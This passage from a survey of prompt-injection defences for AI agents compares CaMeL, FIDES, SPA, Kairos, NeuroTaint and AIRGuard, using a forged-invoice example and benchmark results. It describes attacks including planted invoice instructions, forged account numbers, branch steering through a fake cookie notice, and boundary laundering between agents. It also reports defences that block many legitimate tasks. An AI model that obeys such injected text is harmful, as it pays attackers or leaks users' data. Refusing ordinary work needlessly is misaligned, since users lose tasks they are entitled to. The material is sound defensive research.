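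The example depends on the difference between control flow and data flow. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines control flow as which tool calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the movement of information into the values those calls and conditions use. The dual-model pattern protects the control flow, but Bob's document is misdirected through the data flow.

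### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from and a check before each tool call. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the process, which has four steps:

1. **Planning.** The privileged model, or planner, turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language that models write well.
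2. **Running the program.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program line by line and stores the results of tool calls. When the program needs a fact from a text, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model and requires an answer in a fixed form, such as an email address.
3. **Recording provenance.** The interpreter attaches a record to each value, listing its sources and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these records "capabilities". If the program computes one value from another, the new value's record includes the old one's sources.
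4. **Checking the policy.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the records of the values with a policy for that tool. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The planner writes code to handle results it will never see, so it needs to know their format in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) therefore added a full description of the output format to every tool in their tests, as CaMeL's developers had done. An organisation has to write these descriptions once for each set of tools.

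### The invoice as a program

For the clerk's request to pay the latest invoice, a careless planner might write this program, shown here in simplified notation:

```
invoice = read_invoice("Named supplier")
details = ask_quarantined_model(
            "Find the account number and the amount due",
            invoice)
pay(account = details.account, amount = details.amount)
```

If the invoice contained a hidden instruction to email the supplier register to an outsider, the instruction would fail because the program has no step that sends email and the quarantined model cannot call tools. The hidden text can influence only the two values that the quarantined model returns.

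One of those values is the account number, however, and a forger needs nothing else. The program would pay 8,400 euros to whatever account the invoice names. Preventing this requires a policy for the payment tool:

```
allow pay(account, amount) when
    every source of account is the clerk's request
        or the supplier register
    and amount <= 20000
    and (amount <= 5000 or a manager has approved this payment)
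```

The record for the account number lists the invoice as a source, so the interpreter blocks the payment, even if the number is genuine. A better program gets the number from the register:

```
supplier = look_up_supplier("Named supplier")
pay(account = supplier.account, amount = details.amount)
```

Unlike the company rule in the Progent example, this policy would also stop a forger who printed another registered supplier's account number, because the number would still come from the invoice.

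The record of permitted readers similarly protects confidential data. If a program tried to email part of the register, a policy could check that the recipient was entitled to read it. Neither kind of record helps if the supplier typed 8,400 instead of 4,800, because the invoice is allowed to supply the amount.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent. Some of CaMeL's developers published AgentDojo in 2024. It contains 97 ordinary tasks (40 involving office work, 21 Slack messages, 20 travel and 16 banking) and 35 attack goals, such as sending money to an attacker. Each attack test combines an ordinary task with one of these goals. Researchers measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

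Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's developers do not consider this one of the threats it is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted the quotation as a successful attack.

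Other teams have since rerun CaMeL and found that it protects strongly against attacks but leaves many tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running CaMeL's published code on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent and SecureClaw's own system each completed 59, though a few attacks got past Progent. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL and Progent for this comparison, which may have affected the results.

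Garby and colleagues tested the effect of the policies by running the 16 banking tasks three times each on two models, including Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs on each model, about half as many as without them, and no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. With policies off, a few attacks succeeded. Both sets of reruns come from developers of competing systems, but in both, CaMeL blocked attacks and many legitimate tasks failed.

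Garby and colleagues also measured how much of the protection comes from the fixed plan alone. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking tasks and attacks, the attack requires a tool call or a file that the ordinary task would never use. A planner that has not seen the attacker's text has no reason to include that call or file. In the other 47, the plan already contains everything the attacker needs, as when the invoice program makes a payment, so only a check on the data flow can stop the attack.

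Two attacks in the first group succeeded anyway when the policies were off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner didn't know what the file would contain, so it wrote a program with a separate instruction for each available tool, and the file's contents determined which tool to use. The plan was fixed before the agent read the file, as CaMeL requires, but it allowed almost any action.

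CaMeL also uses more text than an ordinary agent, which makes it slower and more expensive. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task, using an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that OpenAI has since replaced. Some of the expense may be avoidable, because extracting a fact from a text is easier than planning. Willison points out that the quarantined model could be a smaller one on the user's own computer, which would also keep private documents from the company that runs the planner.

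### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A fixed plan works for the invoice because the clerk's request determines all the steps, but many requests don't. Zhou and Zhang observe that a plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, because the agent learns what it needs only by examining intermediate results. If the invoice mentions a credit note in another file, an ordinary agent can open that file and deduct the credit. A CaMeL agent can do so only if the original plan included a step for credit notes.

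Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most of the failures on legitimate tasks in their tests. Some agents also requested measurements from a particular machine or period, received those of a similar one, and continued with the wrong data because their programs did not check for this.

One remedy is to plan for more situations. Foerster and colleagues, who include two of CaMeL's developers, did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner writes a program with many branches, such as one that closes a cookie notice if it appears. The quarantined model describes the screen, a second query checks the description against the expected situation, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. The programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls on AgentDojo.

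They tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. Of 109 tasks that Claude had completed without the defence, it completed 28% at the first attempt with it. At least one of five attempts succeeded for 57% of the tasks, but a user would need some way of recognising the successful one. The agent used 1.88 times as many tokens with the defence as without it.

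An attacker can also influence which of the program's branches the agent takes, without adding any steps. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering", and demonstrated it by putting a fake cookie notice inside an advert. The program contained a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advert and landed on the attacker's website. Comparing the screen with the page's code and consulting other models did not reliably prevent the attack. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to clicks, but ceLLMate avoids this problem by checking web requests instead.

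Another remedy lets the agent add steps after it has read something, but limits what any new step can do. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes programs in Haskell, a programming language in which a program's type can state what effects it may have. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may write only entries from a particular database of publications. The agent can look at the first search result and then write another program, but software checks the new program against the same restriction before it runs.

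Zhou and colleagues report that their approach completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. The advantage was small in one comparison that Garby and colleagues cite. With policies on, the Haskell system completed 8 of the 21 Slack tasks and CaMeL completed 7. Without policies, the Haskell system completed 15. Its developers explain that many of these tasks require flows of information "that no secure policy would admit". A more flexible plan does not help with those tasks, because the policy would still forbid the actions they require.

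Garby and colleagues instead let the planner endorse particular untrusted data, which means marking it as acceptable for a particular use. The planner has to write each endorsement into the program before the agent reads the data. Their agent, Randori, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, even though Randori's own checks were always on. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs across GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5.

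Both successful attacks involved GPT-5.2 and the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but could not do the task. The user had authorised the agent to take the payee from the file, so the provenance records showed nothing wrong. To stop the attack, the agent would have had to judge whether the text was suspicious, and the text can influence that judgment.

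### Writing policies and approving exceptions

CaMeL's protection of data depends on policies that someone has to write and keep up to date, a burden Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he finds them difficult himself. A company could have specialists write the policy for its payment tool, but a private user who wants help with email has no specialists to do this.

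CaMeL asks the user about anything the policy does not clearly allow. Debenedetti and colleagues mention the risk of "user fatigue", and Willison had already predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how many approvals an agent needs. It also criticises the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents, which counts a task as failed if the protected agent would have needed approval but lets the unprotected agent act without any. In practice, companies often require approval for every consequential action an unprotected agent takes. A system like CaMeL could then save the user work, because it needs approval only for actions its policy does not allow.

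Their agent, Prudentia, has access to the policies and tries to choose steps that comply with them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once. For example, if an email contains a to-do list with ten items that each require a protected action, the user can endorse the email instead of approving ten actions separately. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, the label-based system it is built on. The researchers have not tested the method on CaMeL.

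The count assumes the user approves the right actions. Endorsing the email also gives the user only one chance to notice a planted eleventh item, so fewer requests improve security only if people read each one more carefully.

The interpreter must also keep correct records, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's. One arises when a program skips a line. Suppose a program sets "rich" to true, then changes it to false only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that change, so CaMeL does not record that "rich" depends on the balance. If the program then emails an outsider only when "rich" is true, CaMeL allows the email, which reveals that the balance is high. An attacker cannot make the planner write such a program, because the planner never reads the attacker's text, but the planner could write one by accident.

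The other gap is that the software around the interpreter restarts a program after an error. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on secret data, so each attempt can reveal a little of it. Garby and colleagues avoid both problems in their own language. Their computer-checked proofs cover how the language tracks information and assume that someone has labelled the sources correctly.

### Several agents working together

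Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with one instructing others. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's developers, show that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even if every agent uses CaMeL.

In their demonstration, all the agents ran on GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. A user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants' details. The coordinator got the details from a database agent, and the database contained a planted instruction to email them to an outsider. Both agents treated this text as untrusted data, and neither changed its plan. The coordinator then included the summary in a request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. It read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider.

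The researchers call this "boundary laundering". The same could happen if the clerk's agent included the text of an invoice in its instructions to a separate payment agent. They also prove that if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results to one another, some user request will let that data change an agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and named values, which only the interpreter and the quarantined model can open. The interpreter blocks the message if any tool output has influenced the instructions. The values keep their provenance records when they move to the next agent.

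The researchers tested multi-CaMeL by dividing AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents and running 949 attacks on each of five models. They set no policies, so the results reflect only the protection of the control flow.

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
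| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The improvement from 0.5% to zero is small, but it closes a route that an attacker could exploit. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, which the researchers attribute partly to the benchmark. Stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large public tests, so AgentDojo probably understates the need for protection. All five models now have successors.

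The share of completed tasks fell less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of multi-agent industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced this share by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models and 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points across all five models and by less than one point for these two.

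Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only systems in which each agent takes instructions from a single superior. Agents that share a memory or write to one another freely have no clear boundary at which the interpreter could separate instructions from data. Because Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, it can still miss a dependency when a program skips a line. But it does not restart failed programs, so it avoids the other gap that Garby and colleagues found.

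## FIDES: labels that decide which actions may follow from which data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the agent choose each step after seeing the results of earlier ones, but restricts the choice according to labels on the data. CaMeL, by contrast, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) bases FIDES on a long-established branch of computer security that governs where data may go and what it may influence.

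### Biba, Clark and Wilson

Integrity labels go back to Kenneth Biba's 1977 report for MITRE, an American research organisation. Biba gave data and programs integrity levels and barred low-integrity data from influencing anything at a higher level. In one version of his model, a program that reads lower-integrity data drops to that data's level.

Businesses cannot follow this rule strictly, because much of what they record comes from outside. A company could not pay an invoice, for example, if the supplier's figure could never enter its accounts. David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model, based on commercial practice, lets outside data change protected records after the data has passed through a certified procedure. The procedure must either turn each input into a valid record or reject it, and whoever certifies the procedure may not run it.

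In the invoice example, such a procedure might compare the invoice with the original order before entering the amount. This is an early form of endorsement. FIDES follows Biba's rule by default, and much of the later work on it concerns when to allow exceptions.

### Calculating the labels

Like SPIDES, FIDES gives every item an integrity label and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. If the agent derives an item z from x and y, z takes the more restrictive value of each label. So z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted, and its permitted readers are R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y), the people who may read both x and y.

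For the invoice agent, the labels could look like this:

| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Entry in the supplier register | Trusted | Clerk, finance department |
| Invoice | Untrusted | Clerk, finance department, supplier |
| Supplier's email to the clerk | Untrusted | Clerk, supplier |
| Summary of that email | Untrusted | Clerk, supplier |
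| Note comparing the invoice with the register entry | Untrusted | Clerk, finance department |

The summary stays untrusted even if a model wrote it in neutral language, because a planted instruction in the email could have shaped it. The comparison note is untrusted because of the invoice, and the supplier is not allowed to read it because it contains data from the register.

Before a tool call, FIDES checks the same two conditions as SPIDES. A consequential call, such as a payment, must be a trusted action, meaning that nothing untrusted influenced it. A call that sends data out must be a permitted flow, meaning that every recipient may read the data. For a tool that sends data, a company can require both conditions or accept either one. If it accepts either, the clerk can deliberately have the agent send the comparison note to the supplier, but a planted request for the note is blocked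 because it meets neither condition.

The trusted-action policy, read strictly, would block the payment of 8,400 euros because the amount comes from the invoice. To avoid this, FIDES can set a separate requirement for each argument. The company could require a trusted account number and a trusted decision to pay, but accept an untrusted amount. The ceiling of 20,000 euros and the manager's approval would need their own checks, since the labels do not record an amount's size or who has approved it.

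### How one untrusted item taints the rest

These calculations are straightforward when ordinary software combines two known values. But a language model produces its output from the whole prompt, and nobody can reliably determine which parts influenced that output. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of everything in the prompt. Security researchers call this spread of a restrictive label "tainting".

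Suppose the model reads the invoice, then looks up the supplier and correctly copies the account number from the register. The payment call is still untrusted, because the invoice was in the prompt when the model proposed it, so the policy blocks a correct payment. The policy would also block the payment if a hidden sentence in the invoice had led the model to pay a different registered supplier, and FIDES cannot distinguish the two cases.

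FIDES reduces tainting by hiding untrusted data behind variables, an idea it takes from the dual-model pattern. The payment could then go through in four steps:

1. The model calls the tool that reads the invoice. FIDES stores the text and shows the model only the name of a variable.
2. The model looks up the supplier. The register is trusted, so the model sees the account number.
3. The model has a second model, which has no tools, find the amount due in the stored invoice. FIDES puts the answer in another variable and labels it untrusted.
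4. The model proposes a payment using the account number and the name of the amount variable. FIDES fills in the amount, checks the label of each argument and makes the payment.

The model can also reveal a variable, which taints the prompt from then on. This gives FIDES some of the flexibility that CaMeL lacks. If the invoice mentions a credit note in another file, the agent can read the invoice and then open that file, because reading a file is not a consequential action. The agent can then no longer make the payment by itself, but it can give the clerk the corrected amount.

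### What a yes-or-no answer can decide

Sometimes the agent's next step depends on text hidden from the model. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and to create a calendar event if it finds one. The model has to know whether the emails contain a request, but revealing them would taint the prompt.

The agent can instead accept only "yes" or "no" from the second model. FIDES records the answer's type alongside its labels. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer, but not untrusted text, to influence an action. Costa and colleagues argue that such an answer is unlikely to carry an attack by itself because it has no room for instructions.

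However, one short answer can have serious consequences, as with the draft awaiting approval for release. If the agent asks whether the supplier's email shows a manager's approval, a false statement in the email could lead to the release of 8,400 euros.

Several answers together can also convey more information than one. Ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, enough to select one supplier from a register of a thousand. FIDES's rule for combining types gives two yes-or-no answers the same type as one, so the label does not show how many answers the agent has relied on.

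Accepting a constrained answer is a form of endorsement, and checking only the answer's format falls well short of what Clark and Wilson required. A safer policy would also specify which source may answer which question, and for which decision. For example, the agent may rely on an email when deciding whether to add a meeting to a calendar, but it should rely only on the company's approval system to establish whether a manager has approved a payment. Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of the version they tested because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them, so their results do not show how safe the feature is.

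### When data decides whether a step runs

Data can also influence an action without appearing in it. Suppose the clerk tells the agent to pay 8,400 euros to the registered supplier if the supplier's email reports that the goods have arrived:

```
if email_reports_delivery == "yes":
    pay(account = supplier.account, amount = 8400)
```

The account number comes from the register and the amount from the clerk, so every value in the payment is trusted. But the email still determines whether the company pays, which security researchers call an implicit flow.

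FIDES covers part of this problem. If the model reads the email itself, the tainted prompt makes the payment untrusted. If the model receives only a yes-or-no answer, a policy may let the payment through. FIDES also does not stop an observer who sees which tools the agent calls from learning something about secret data. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would bar an agent that had read secret data from almost any tool with publicly visible effects.

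Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, take the stricter approach. Their planner writes a complete plan for each request in a small language designed for checking, and SPA checks all the labels before any step runs. Each step has a control label, which combines the labels of all the conditions and loops that surround it. The label SPA checks is

label of the step = control label ⊔ labels of the values it uses,

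where ⊔ means taking the more restrictive label. In the delivery example, the control label is untrusted because the condition depends on the email. The payment therefore becomes untrusted too, and SPA rejects the whole plan.

Steps in an "else" branch get the same control label because the email also determines whether they run. Values set inside a branch cannot be used outside it, so a plan cannot contain the kind of skipped line that CaMeL's records do not capture.

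SPA also keeps labels on data the agent stores between requests. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, SPA's planner receives a description of the stored item but not its contents, and the account number is still labelled untrusted when a step retrieves it. An agent that stored the details without labels could treat them as something the user had said.

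This strictness prevents SPA from completing many ordinary tasks. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model that predates the GPT-6 series. Turning on label checks reduced successful attacks from four of 949 to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. With the checks on, SPA rejected about 53% of all plans, mostly because an untrusted result supplied a value to a tool that required trusted input.

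In this test, fixing the plan stopped nearly all the attacks, and the labels added little protection while almost halving the number of completed tasks. The benchmark probably understates the labels' value, because most of its attacks plant instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. Labels matter more against a forged account number in a payment the user requested. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each argument and allowing narrowly limited endorsement to recover some of the lost tasks.

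### Tasks completed with FIDES

Costa and colleagues also tested FIDES on AgentDojo. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o agents completed without an attack present.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
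| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows how tainting reduced task completion. The ordinary agent could not hide untrusted text, so the checks blocked much of what it tried to do after reading any. Hiding that text recovered part of the loss, and FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks, averaged over the four task types. Travel was an exception. The checks did not reduce the ordinary agent's completion rate there, because many travel tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaks. GPT-4o also often mishandled FIDES's variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

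Better models cannot remove every failure. The correct steps depend on what the agent reads in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The trusted-action policy is supposed to prevent the agent from doing this if the file is untrusted.

One banking task succeeded for the wrong reason. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the trusted amounts and dates but never looked at the hidden descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. FIDES allowed the change because nothing untrusted had influenced the decision, but a trusted label does not mean that the agent has looked at enough evidence.

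Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded cases that AgentDojo had scored wrongly or that the policy allowed. They had labelled as untrusted every data field that at least one AgentDojo attack used. This tests whether the checks work when the labels are right, but a company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will appear.

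### How many approvals an agent needs

When a policy blocks an action, the agent can ask a person to approve it and continue the task. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how many approvals four agents needed on AgentDojo. Their ordinary agent needs approval for every consequential action. The other three ask only when an action does not comply with the label policy. One of these three, Prudentia, also takes the policies into account when planning.

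| Model | Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary agent | 72.2% | 28.0% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary agent with labels | 72.2% | 38.4% | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 50.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 61.4% | 42.5% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary agent | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
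| GPT-5 | Ordinary agent with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

The figures are averages over five runs of the benchmark. Adding labels to the ordinary agent reduced approvals because the labels showed that some actions were safe to run without approval. The number of tasks the agent completed did not change.

Whether planning around the policies helped depended on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed about three times as many approvals as FIDES. The researchers highlight a 1.9-fold reduction with o4-mini, but with GPT-5, a larger model, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES. OpenAI has since replaced all these models, and the trend suggests that newer ones would benefit from knowing the policies.

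Prudentia decides whether it is worth asking the user to endorse untrusted text. In one test, a user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link from an email. The agent planned no consequential actions, so it read the untrusted text without asking, even though this tainted its prompt. If it had needed to act on the text, it could have asked the user to endorse it. Kolluri and colleagues did not add a similar option for making confidential data generally available, because whether private information should be shared depends on the situation, so the user has to approve each disclosure separately.

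The researchers counted these approvals from logs and did not test whether a person would notice a bad request. Prudentia costs more to run than the simpler agents. With GPT-4o, it cost an estimated 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the ordinary agent with labels.

### Tracking influence through a model

Researchers disagree about how to label a model's output. FIDES assumes that everything in the prompt influenced the output, which avoids missing an influence but blocks legitimate actions. Costa and colleagues mention a more precise method from earlier research, which identifies the messages that influenced the answer and has the model regenerate it from those alone. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label because the model did not see the other messages.

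Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) argue in *KAIROS* that labelling a whole prompt blocks too many actions. In their example, an agent that has read a paper on the web can no longer add a summary of it to a local file. FIDES could avoid this by passing the summary in a variable, but only if developers rebuild the agent to use variables. Kairos works with an unmodified agent, including one whose code the operator cannot see. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and checks the files and network requests that leave the machine.

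Kairos cannot track how the agent produced a value, so it relabels the value at this boundary. It treats a value as trusted if the same value, ignoring capitalisation and spaces, has already arrived from a trusted source. The account number in a payment request would pass if it matched the one in the register, even if the agent had read the invoice in between. A forged number would fail because it would not match any value from a trusted source.

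If a value fails this test, Kairos can hold back a file change or an outgoing request instead of refusing it, while the agent continues with a temporary copy or a stand-in reply. A person or a separate language model then decides whether to release the action, based on the user's task and what the agent has done since. This decision can wait unless the agent needs a real reply to continue.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% and completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. When the researchers made it refuse every action it would normally hold for review, it completed only 42.7%, and the attack rate hardly changed. The matching rule therefore provided most of the security, while the later review let the agent complete more ordinary tasks. The benchmark only simulates its tools, so Kairos received named tool calls that it would not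 receive at a real system boundary, where its rules would be harder to write.

Matching can fail when the agent rewrites a value. Kairos can no longer match a rewritten trusted value, so it sends a legitimate action for review, and it may let a rewritten secret leak. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise values. Matching also misses the case that Santos-Grueiro raised, in which a hidden sentence makes the agent choose another registered supplier. FIDES would block this payment if the model had read the invoice, because the FIDES label covers the model's decision as well as the number.

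*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that instead estimates influence from the agent's logs after it has acted. NeuroTaint compares meanings as well as words, so it can connect a document to a paraphrase of it. If none of the document's content appears in an action, NeuroTaint removes or changes the document in its analysis and estimates whether the agent would still have taken that action. This resembles the test for whether the outdated wiki at Amazon was advisory, and it has the same weakness when another source repeats the claim. NeuroTaint also tracks data that an agent stores in one session and uses in another.

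Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios built from 20 agent frameworks. It found 93.5% of the influences present, and 92.1% of those it reported were real. Its combined score on these two measures was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because FIDES is designed to block unsafe actions and to err towards overestimating influence.

NeuroTaint missed 6.5% of the influences, and an attacker who can keep rewording a document could search for others it misses. It also examines an action only after the agent has taken it, so it could not have stopped a payment to a forged account. But it could help the finance department find which document had led to the payment, even if the agent had read it days earlier.

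## AIRGuard: information from any source, permission only from the user or policy

AIRGuard is a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. CaMeL and FIDES mainly check where the values in a call came from, while AIRGuard checks who gave permission for the call's effect. *AIRGuard*, published in May 2026, sets out the central rule that untrusted content may inform the agent's reasoning but cannot authorise a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent such as a sent email, an edited file or a payment. Only the user or the organisation's policy can authorise one. The paper uses the term "authority confusion" for cases in which an agent treats something it has read as permission.

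### A correct address can belong to the wrong recipient

In Zhou and Zhang's example, a grant allows an agent to send a report only to Alice. The directory that identifies her may also list Bob's accurate address, so a check that accepts any recipient from the directory would let the agent send the report to him.

A value from an untrusted source can also be acceptable. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which presents a related system called SARA, describes a similar request in which the agent learns the report's file identifier only from search results. The agent may use the identifier, but it may not follow a request in the same results to send a copy to an outsider, because that would expand the grant. *ToolFence* (2026) notes that an expansion is harder to notice when an attacker changes only the account in a legitimate payment, because the agent still calls the expected tool.

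### How AIRGuard decides

AIRGuard first converts every call into a common form, because agents can produce the same effect in several ways. An agent might pay an invoice through a banking tool or by running a command. The common form records the capability the call uses, its target, its effect and the resource that influenced it.

The guard then compares the call with an authority record. For the payment of 8,400 euros, the record could look like this:

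| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The clerk, within the company's payment policy, and the manager who approved the sum |
| Subject | The invoice agent |
| Scope | A payment of 8,400 euros to the named supplier's account in the register |
| Lifetime | Until the agent finishes the task |
| Allowed capabilities | Read the invoice, read the register, pay |

AIRGuard keeps the issuer separate from the influencing resource, so an invoice can influence a call but can never issue a permission.

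AIRGuard derives the authority for each step from the authority for the whole task, so a step can use only calls that the record allows for the task. Progent applies a similar test to policy updates, but lets a person approve an update that expands permissions.

The rule is particularly useful when one agent passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who authorises a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message in the inbox requests a payment. The coordinator forwards the request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction, and the finance agent pays. The payment system receives valid credentials but no information that the user wanted only a summary. If the finance agent had inherited the coordinator's read-only authority, a guard could have blocked the payment.

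AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive calls, partly by having a language model simulate their effects. A high estimate can make the decision stricter, but a low one can never permit an action that the record does not cover. So if nobody authorised a payment, an attacker cannot get it approved by convincing the model that it is harmless.

### The invoice payment under AIRGuard

The agent first reads the invoice. It is authorised only to read at this step, so a hidden instruction to pay immediately would fail, even though the agent will need the payment tool later. The agent then looks up the supplier in the register.

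In the payment call, the capability is "pay", the target is the supplier's registered account, and the effect is the transfer of 8,400 euros. The invoice is an influencing resource because the agent used it to determine the amount. The whole call falls within the record, so AIRGuard can allow it even though an untrusted document influenced it. FIDES would block the same payment under a strict trusted-action policy.

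If the agent instead proposes an account number from a forged invoice, the target is outside the scope and AIRGuard blocks the payment, however low the estimated risk. If the record does cover the payment, AIRGuard may still block it when the estimated risk is too high, for example because someone changed the register entry an hour earlier.

A hidden sentence in the invoice might also direct the agent to pay another registered supplier. The record above would prevent this payment because it names only one supplier. A looser record that allowed payments to any registered supplier would permit it, so AIRGuard would have to recognise the attack through its risk estimate.

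### Results on AgentTrap and DTAP-150

AIRGuard's developers tested it on two benchmarks. AgentTrap contains 91 attacks and 50 ordinary tasks. Its attacks arrive in "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that outside developers write for agents. DTAP-150 contains 100 attacks and 50 ordinary tasks from coding, finance, law, file management and telecommunications.

The comparison included two other defences. ARGUS checks whether trustworthy evidence justifies the agent's decisions. MELON runs the agent again with part of its input masked and compares the resulting tool calls. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

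| Benchmark and model | No defence | AIRGuard | ARGUS | MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 25.3% |
| AgentTrap, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.0% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% | 8.8% | 22.0% | 18.7% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.7% | 9.9% | 25.3% | 26.4% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

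According to its code page, AIRGuard had the lowest attack success rate of all the defences compared, but these figures do not fully support that. ARGUS did equally well on AgentTrap with both Claude models, and ARGUS and MELON both did slightly better than AIRGuard on DTAP-150 with Haiku. With GPT-5.4-mini, more AgentTrap attacks succeeded against ARGUS and MELON than with no defence. This suggests that the results vary between runs or that these two defences were poorly suited to the benchmark.

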